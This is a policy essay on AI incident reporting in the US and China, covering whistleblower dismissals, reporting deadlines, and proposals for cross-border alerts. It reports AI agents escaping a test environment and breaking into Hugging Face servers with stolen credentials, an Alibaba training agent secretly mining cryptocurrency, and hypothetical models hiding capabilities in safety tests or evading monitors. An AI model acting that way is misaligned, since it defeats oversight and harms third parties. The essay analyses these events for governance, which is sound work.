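Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and developers must give them the materials they reasonably need. The auditors will check whether a developer followed its own published procedures, not whether its models are safe, so a developer could pass by following weak procedures.

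### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need a company's staff to speak to them openly. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a breach of trust but did not describe them, and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

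The researchers said the company had put its own interests before safety. Korbak wrote that he had been told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident disclosed in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had left their testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

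Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The public evidence doesn't show whether that happened, or that OpenAI wanted to keep METR from learning about a danger. METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August. Two weeks after the dismissals became public, it reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

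The dismissals could still discourage other employees. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their case had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is plausible because the company has not explained which conversations were acceptable. American pilots can read in advance which reports the FAA will not punish. Without a similar guide, an AI researcher who has seen a colleague lose his job over unspecified communications is safest telling evaluators less.

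California's law offers limited protection to employees responsible for managing critical risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, the law protects them when they report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not protect reports to METR, even when the company has invited it in, so employees who talk to METR depend on their employer's permission or some other legal protection.

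The special protection also applies only to serious concerns. An employee who merely thinks a test was careless, or a public report sounded too confident, may not have evidence of a substantial danger. Outside evaluators most need to hear these early, uncertain observations. California separately protects all employees who report suspected legal violations to the government, but as the police tip shows, a worrying event may not violate any law.

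### What competition brings out and what it keeps hidden

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and both disclosed break-ins by their models in July. Fortune reports that OpenAI followed in September with six accounts of "unexpected or concerning" behavior. After one leading company admits such incidents, customers and journalists are more likely to ask the others about theirs, so silence becomes more suspicious. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The two companies may also have disclosed the break-ins because the affected organizations had their own evidence and could have gone public first.

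Several independent organizations can now notice or publicize a problem. The UK institute released its own results, METR criticized both companies, and reporters covered the OpenAI dismissals within a day of the company's statement. None of them needed approval from a central authority that controlled disclosure. This is an advantage of a decentralized system, and the laws did little to create it.

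Competition also gives companies a reason to withhold information. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the evidence might help rivals. Some of it concerned how fast AI is improving, which matters for judging the danger. Anthropic may be right about the commercial risk, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment without trusting METR.

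Searching for incidents can also put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers have each had four similar incidents. One searches hundreds of millions of records, finds all four and publishes them. The other doesn't search and truthfully says that it knows of none. Customers see four incidents at the first company and none at the second, so some may choose the second even though it knows less about its own models.

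## How do Chinese AI labs report incidents?

Chinese AI companies compete for customers, as American ones do, so a developer in either country risks a disadvantage if it searches its records and publishes what it finds. But a Chinese company also needs state approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, and several agencies can demand information from it or order it to stop.

### A market with several regulators

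DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies decide which models to build, and no ministry runs their laboratories the way one ran the Soviet reactor program. The state mainly controls what they may release and what the public may read. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a generative AI service gets clearance mainly by registering with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which requires a security assessment from developers of large language models.

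Competition may weaken even this control. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a note on China's national safety standard for generative AI, the Georgetown University research center CSET found it unclear whether anyone could enforce the standard's stricter parts, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration".

The state is also less unified than the word "centralized" suggests. The CAC oversees online content and data, the industry ministry handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the police deal with cybercrime. Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" because agencies with overlapping duties check one another. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* cites Wenlong Li's similar argument that labels such as "state-led" overlook competing interests within each country and the gap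 between written rules and enforcement.

No single authority directs research across Chinese labs, but each lab must report incidents to several agencies. It must report a flaw in its software to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. It reports a serious cyberattack on its servers to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

### Reports within hours

China's main rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services through one. This includes AI companies, although the rules were not written with them in mind.

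The rules sort incidents into four tiers, and companies have to report the top three. An incident belongs to a tier if it reaches any one of that tier's thresholds. These are some of the thresholds in PwC's *China’s cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026):

| | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
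| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Complete outage of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| People who lose essential services, such as water | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must tell the police and the authority that protects their sector within an hour of learning of an incident. If the incident is major or worse, that authority then has 30 minutes to inform national officials, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

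Most AI companies would presumably fall into the general category, where companies have four hours to report an incident to the CAC's provincial office. If the incident is major, that office then has one hour to tell the CAC in Beijing. Even this slower route takes five hours at most, while California allows 15 days for most AI incidents. The first report can be incomplete, but within 30 days of resolving the incident the company must explain what caused it, who was responsible and what it has learned.

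The slower route is indirect because it runs through a provincial office. An office that wanted to protect a successful local company could hold back a report, as officials in Hubei did with early COVID-19 cases. Anyone can also report a major incident to a national hotline, 12387, so an employee can bypass both the company and the province. But China Law Library's full translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, contains no protection for employees who call the hotline.

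The rules leave the size of fines to other laws. If a late, missing or false report leads to serious harm, both the company and the people responsible face heavier penalties. Officials may reduce or waive penalties if the company had taken reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it on time. This resembles a weak safe harbor, because a Chinese manager must report within four hours without knowing whether officials will later consider the company's precautions good enough. American pilots know the conditions for immunity before they file a report.

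The company is also the first to judge how serious the incident was. If it estimates its loss at 4.8 million yuan instead of 5.2 million, and the incident reaches no other threshold, it doesn't have to report it. Chinese mine managers had a similar choice when they reported deaths.

### Would a misbehaving model count?

Under these rules, an event is a cybersecurity incident only if it harms networks, information systems or data and has a bad effect on the country, society or economy. The cause can be almost anything, including a software defect, so an AI model could cause an incident.

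A Chinese lab might discover that its model recognized a safety test and hid its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus. China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents would not apply, because no network failed and no data leaked. California would require a report if the deception showed a materially higher risk.

The tiers include a broad clause for other incidents that seriously threaten national security or the public interest. A regulator could use it to move an unusual event into a higher tier, but only if the event meets the basic definition.

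*Let It Flow*, a technical paper published at the end of December 2025 by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how a firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in, but then traced the traffic to an AI agent in training. The agent had, without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

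The agent arguably harmed an information system by diverting its processors. But unless the event met another threshold, the team had to report it only if the direct loss reached 5 million yuan. If a processor costs $2 an hour, that is about 350,000 hours, or 1,000 processors running for two weeks. The firewall alarms make a loss that large unlikely, so the team probably had no duty to report the event under these rules.

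If a Chinese model broke into another company's servers, as American models did in 2026, the break-in would probably meet the definition, but it would still have to reach one of the thresholds. The duty to report would seem to fall on the company whose servers the model damaged, which might not know that an AI model was responsible. The theft of a model's weights is more likely to be reportable, because the loss could easily exceed 5 million yuan and officials might classify the weights as "important data".

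### Rules written for AI

China's AI rules require some reporting, but mostly for other kinds of harm. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, a company that discovers its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service to break the law. Illegal content includes calls to overthrow the state, terrorist propaganda and pornography. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that misbehaves before release.

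In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee added guidelines for responding to security incidents in generative AI services. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guidelines cover ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks. Severity depends partly on business losses and on the importance of the service and its data. These guidelines also apply to services in use.

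In May 2026, Chinese regulators introduced a framework for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* notes that earlier Chinese rules focused on registration, content and data. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, the new framework provides for mandatory standards, government registration and product recalls in high-risk sectors such as health care, and leaves low-risk sectors to regulate themselves. It also aims for 70 percent adoption of agents in major industries by 2027.

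A recall depends on someone telling the regulator about the fault. It also can't retrieve a model that people have already downloaded, which matters in China because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models.

The newest rules, in force since July 15, 2026, cover chatbots that act as companions or provide emotional support. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University warns that users may reveal private information, become addicted or easy to manipulate, and in extreme cases harm themselves. The rules ban virtual partners for minors, for example, and require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

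If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If the company finds a major safety risk in the service itself, the rules on human-like services require it to keep records and take measures such as restricting or suspending the service. The article on major risks does not require the company to tell the authorities.

The authorities can still learn of the risk from the company's assessment of its service. The company must carry out this assessment and send the results to the CAC's provincial office before launch, after a major change, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It must also do so if a safety risk could affect national security or the public interest. The assessment must cover how the company dealt with any major risks it found. Unlike the cybersecurity rules, these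 rules set no deadline in hours or days.

When a company breaks the rules on human-like AI services, officials first punish it under other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, the largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if someone's life or health has suffered. A large company would care much less about such a fine than about an order to stop the service, which officials can issue if a violation is serious or the company refuses to correct it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that services for internal use or research would probably fall outside the rules.

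Ethics rules issued in spring 2026 cover more of a lab's internal work. They require organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up review committees. Some high-risk projects, including systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical, also need an expert review that the government organizes. These reviews could reveal a danger before release, but they assess planned projects, so they can't replace reports on what a model later did.

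### What Chinese labs publish

In December 2025, the American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies. It found that 60 percent of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers.

The program behind the review exists to promote the view that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race, so it had an interest in finding that American companies behave better. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and a few disputed cases would not close the gap between 60 percent and zero. But by the same count, 40 percent of the American firms published nothing of the kind.

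The Alibaba team published its account of its cryptocurrency-mining agent two weeks after the review, apparently voluntarily. The account shows that at least one Chinese lab has disclosed what its model did wrong. But it was a short passage in a long paper about training methods, so a regulator or a rival lab could easily have missed it.

DeepSeek had published unflattering safety results before the review. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, it rated its R1 model's built-in safety as moderate and warned that attackers could get the model to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives. The American Security Project may have left this out because it was looking for reports of actual threats rather than test results.

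*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists white papers and frameworks on safety and security from other Chinese companies, including Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the security company 360. Their subjects include the security of computing infrastructure and of the platforms that run models. Such papers can explain how a company protects its systems without disclosing any incidents. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety in China, have published a framework for managing the most serious risks and released a second version in July 2026.

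Once a company has published a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the company's permission, for example to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack. But they can't find out what it did during training, so nobody outside Alibaba's team could have discovered the mining by studying the finished model.

Chinese labs may keep internal incident reports and tell the CAC or the industry ministry a great deal, even though no reports are published. The EU also keeps its reports of serious AI incidents confidential, so outsiders can't count those either. When reports are confidential, other labs can learn from an incident only if the authority passes on the lesson.

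Chinese labs have their own reasons not to report incidents. Under the rules on human-like services, officials who learn of an incident can summon the company's top executives. A company can also be penalized for telling the right people in the wrong order, as Alibaba Cloud was when it was suspended over the Log4j vulnerability.

### An assessment of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues also examined how well 24 countries, including China, the United States, India and several European countries, had prepared for the risks of advanced AI by the end of August 2026. About two thirds had "relatively stable arrangements" for monitoring AI risks, but only about a quarter had them for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

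The World Internet Conference, based in Beijing, convened the work. It grew out of an annual meeting that the CAC and the Zhejiang provincial government started in 2014. Qiao and Zeng work at Chinese institutions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. The listed contributors include employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the AI developer MiniMax, so some companies that would have to report incidents had a chance to comment. The report presents its conclusions as those of its writing group and does not rank countries.

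A country had to meet three conditions to count as having stable arrangements:

- It has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
- A law or formal rule requires people or companies to report them.
- Since 2024, officials have published a record of receiving or handling a specific AI incident.

None of these conditions mentions near misses. The top tier adds formal arrangements for sharing information, but a country can qualify instead with an official response to an incident in a public database. The figure of one quarter therefore doesn't show how many countries collect reports of near misses.

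The third condition also favors openness, because a country that kept every report confidential would fail it no matter how well its system worked. Qiao and colleagues point out that an arrangement might exist even where they found no evidence of one.

To count, rules had to mention AI explicitly, so China's cybersecurity reporting rules would not count by themselves, although its generative AI measures might. The EU's AI Act counts for France, Germany and Italy, and state laws such as California's can count for the United States.

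### Who can judge a model, and who can stop it?

A report is useful only if the person who receives it understands the danger and can act on it. Asia Society argues that neither China nor the United States has an institution that can do both well for advanced AI.

The CAC can refuse to clear a service, but no Chinese agency with that kind of authority specializes in judging the dangers of the most capable models. Much of the expertise is at research institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads. These institutions can test models but have no power to block their release. China's main counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is a network of existing organizations, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. Asia Society sees less cooperation between testers and companies in China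 than in the United States, where government specialists have tested models from several leading labs.

Those American specialists work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. They have no power to stop a release either, and their agreements with companies are voluntary. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

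China has one advantage once a warning reaches the CAC. The agency answers to a Communist Party commission that includes Cai Qi, one of Xi Jinping's closest associates, so Asia Society expects its assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. But a tester in Shanghai who found that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus would first have to convince officials whose main experience is with online content and data.

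## Which lessons carry over to AI labs, and could rival countries share warnings?

Testers in Shanghai or Washington who can't stop a release could still collect warnings. Pilots are willing to report to NASA partly because it has no power over airlines. But AI differs from aviation in other ways, so a scheme copied directly from the airlines would miss much of what goes wrong in AI labs.

### Where the precedents fit badly

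Six weeks separated United's near miss outside Dulles from the TWA crash, long enough for a warning to have reached the TWA crew. AI labs may have less time, because every copy of a model has the same flaws and many copies run at once. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million tasks and handles 100 million tasks a day. Ten companies might each see one odd result on the first day and have no reason to connect it with the other nine.

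*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found no way in either California's or the EU's rules to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The paper also found similar gaps elsewhere. One advantage of identical copies is that a developer can change every copy on its own servers at once, though it can't change weights that people have already downloaded.

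Many AI near misses also have no victim, such as when a model deceives its developer in a test, and the developer usually holds the only records. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep and search those records. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, suggest an AI equivalent of the flight recorder, which could save technical data about a model and its surroundings during an incident. They expect companies to worry about trade secrets and security.

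Finally, some warnings are dangerous to publish. If a user tricks a model into explaining how to grow a deadly virus, other labs need to know which trick worked, but publishing it would also help attackers. Software makers have the same problem until they release a patch. Wei and Heim point out that developers may not be able to fix an AI model as easily, so the details might have to stay secret for much longer than 90 days.

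### Seven choices and one workable scheme

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven features. One is how far a danger has developed. Here they add a stage called a "situation" between a hazard and a near miss. In a situation, the flawed system has come into contact with the outside world. They don't recommend a single combination of features, but the one in the table would suit AI labs.

| Feature | Options | A workable choice for AI labs |
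|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with enforcement left to a separate regulator |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, outsiders, users or victims, to a company, a regulator or another body | Developers, their staff, outside testers and users, to a technical body that can't fine anyone |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, plus break-ins that a model carries out |
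| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for everyone else |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audits or penalties | Warnings to other developers, public summaries and occasional audits |

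The definition of a near miss matters most, because companies can exploit a vague one. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that denied faults were safety-related when the regulator asked about them, including one that later recalled cars for the same faults. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts that included the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

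An AI rule should therefore name events that a developer can recognize. It could cover a model acting on a website or account outside its task, a model getting around a limit or monitor, and a safeguard that the developer wrongly thought was working. Anthropic disclosed examples of all three in 2026, though it had no clear legal duty to report any of them.

The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours of finding such an event and a fuller account within 30 days. It would also have to search its records every week. Within another week, the technical body would describe the event to other developers without naming the company. Those developers would have to check their own models and reply, which NASA can't require of the organizations it alerts.

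In the United States, the obvious recipient for such reports is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from five leading developers and can't punish them. But Asia Society says that in April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. A developer might therefore reasonably doubt that the center could keep a report from the rest of the government. The recipient would need legal limits on who can see reports, and a head whom the White House can't easily dismiss.

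### Why voluntary reports are not enough

The American railroad regulator tried to copy the airlines by setting up a confidential program, which NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because competition discourages them from sharing information and their employees have almost no unions, which help run some of the airline programs.

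Dixon and Frase, writing for CSET, propose a hybrid reporting system. Developers would have to report certain incidents, other organizations and professionals could report voluntarily, and the public would have its own channel. The federal government would set minimum requirements that agencies could adapt, and an independent board would investigate serious incidents. They point to American hospitals, where national figures were hard to compile because states adopted a common list of reportable events differently.

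Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes what companies do. In a study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent. But Dixon and Frase leave open which AI incidents developers would have to report, and they define an incident as an event that caused harm, which would exclude near misses. The hybrid would work better for AI if its mandatory part covered the recognizable near misses described above.

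### Reporting without liability

A developer may still keep quiet if its report could be used against it in court. Suppose a model has damaged a customer's records. If the developer says nothing, the customer has a 10 percent chance of tracing the damage to the model and winning $200 million, so the expected cost of silence is $20 million. If the developer reports the damage and the report can be used as evidence, the chance rises to 60 percent and the expected cost to $120 million, a difference so large that California's maximum fine would hardly affect the developer's choice.

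Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report but let the customer sue on other evidence. If the chance of losing then rose only to 15 percent, reporting would cost the developer an extra $10 million instead of $100 million. A substantial fine for failing to report could outweigh that cost.

The objection is that this protects negligent companies. A developer that skipped a basic test could report the accident promptly and keep the best evidence out of court. This is less of a problem in aviation, where radar and flight recorders supply other evidence. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence, so protecting its report could amount to near-immunity.

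A better rule would stop the customer's lawyers from using the report but let them demand the logs behind it, which the law would require the developer to keep. Employees should get broader protection than companies, because an engineer rarely profits from a skipped test. Some negligent developers would still escape liability, but defects also stay hidden under the present system. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public.

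### Would one national project hear more?

Some people want to replace competing Western labs with a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives arguments for and against this. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. But fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes.

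Forethought thinks centralizing might reduce racing only slightly. Teams inside one project could still race each other, regulation could slow several companies down, and a single Western project might prompt China to speed up. Competition can also reward companies for publishing safety research and examining each other's systems. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain.

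The 737 MAX case supports the argument about racing, but it also shows that competitors can check little from outside. AI labs can test each other's released models, but they can't read a rival's internal records, as Airbus couldn't read Boeing's.

The most useful outside checks on AI labs have come from METR and the UK AI Security Institute, neither of which competes with the labs. A single centralized project could also give them access, but a government that considered the project vital to national security would probably restrict it. At Oak Ridge, wartime secrecy kept even the workers from recognizing a danger. The engineers who tested Chernobyl's control rods also worked within one state program, and no independent organization could publish what they found.

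A single project has a clearer advantage after a warning arrives, because one decision can end its use of a dangerous training method, while labs that decide separately may not all stop. A regulator that could order every lab to stop using the method would provide much of the same benefit without merging the labs. For handling warnings, several labs under such a regulator seem better than one project, as long as outside evaluators have a legal right to see the labs' records.

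### Why a rival might share a warning

Chinese and Western regulators cannot order each other's labs to stop. Each side can only warn the other, and doing so can be in its own interest.

Suppose an American lab discovers that a training method makes AI agents copy themselves onto other people's computers. Warning China would cost the United States $1 billion in lost advantage and embarrassment. Without a warning, there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese lab will use the method and cause an accident that does $10 billion of damage in America. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of $2 billion, so warning China is cheaper even if American officials care nothing about the damage there. If the accident would do only $2 billion of damage in America, the expected cost of silence would fall to $400 million, and silence would be cheaper. Warnings about accidents that can cross borders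 are therefore the best ones for rival countries to share first.

A quick call could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American power company by accident, American officials might take it for a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent had escaped, so whoever received the call would have reason to be suspicious unless the caller helped stop the agent.

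Either side might also suspect that its rival's warning about a training method was a trick to slow it down. If the warning explained how to check for the problem, the side receiving it could test its own models instead of relying on trust. This works for many accidents, but not when the check would teach someone how to make a weapon.

Fear of exposing weakness is harder to remove. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials favor talks partly because the talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, a motive Chinese officials can also read about. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Sharing more complex technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each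 side risked revealing sensitive information. A first agreement on AI should therefore require sharing very little technical detail.

### What governments have agreed so far

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. Using the framework would make reports easier to compare, but it doesn't require anyone to send one. Qiao and colleagues recommend building on it. They found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries they assessed had stable arrangements for sharing risk information and cases across borders and holding joint exercises.

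On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

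In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. It also published an action plan that supported sharing information about threats, although Wei and Heim found it unclear how this would work. Other governments may distrust a body based in China, and China may distrust one led by the United States. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

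The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Asia Society mainly blames staffing, saying the officials in charge lacked technical expertise and authority over advanced models. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on new talks in May 2026. In September the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed alerts about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). It kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

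Days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official Chinese text, which refers to "AI incidents", and the American one, which refers to "SI incidents". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two terms may therefore mean the same thing, but a channel limited to unusually powerful models would miss accidents with ordinary ones.

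A mistake from the spring of 2026 shows why the definition matters. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report that an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and that it wrongly concluded the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst realized the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Neither official text makes clear whether the channel would cover such an event, and 虎嗅网 notes that the two sides have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat.

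The next round was due in November in Shenzhen. As of November 17, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The smallest useful exchange

The two governments could begin by warning each other only about AI systems that their operators can't control and that have reached, or could soon reach, computers in the other country. For example, the United States would have to warn China if agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face's servers had entered a company's network in Shanghai. Like the 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents, the agreement would cover only dangers that might cross a border.

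Within 24 hours of learning about the event, the government would tell a permanent contact in the other country what had happened, when it began, whether it was still going on and how to recognize it. It would not have to name the company or explain how the model was trained. The recipient would agree not to publish the notice or use it to justify trade restrictions. Both governments could probably accept this, because it wouldn't require China to loosen censorship or the United States to give up its chip controls. If the arrangement worked, the two governments could also report near misses, which nuclear operators already share through WANO.

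Neither side could easily prove that the other had reported everything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state. But some incidents would become public anyway, through victims, journalists or security researchers, and each side could check these against the notices it had received. If each incident had an independent 30 percent chance of becoming public, a government that hid one would probably keep it secret, but one that hid five would have an 83 percent chance of being exposed at least once.

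Two routines would help. The contacts could make a monthly test call to check that someone answers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Each government could also send a monthly statement, even when it had nothing to report. Officials would then have to sign a false statement to hide an incident, and could not later claim that failing to report it was an oversight. However, they might truthfully report no incidents only because nobody had looked for any.

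Each government also has to hear about an incident before it can warn the other. Beijing might not hear about a break-in that fell below every Chinese reporting threshold. American developers send their mandatory reports to state offices. Unless a new rule also required them to tell the federal government, the American contact might learn about an escaped agent from the Chinese contact.
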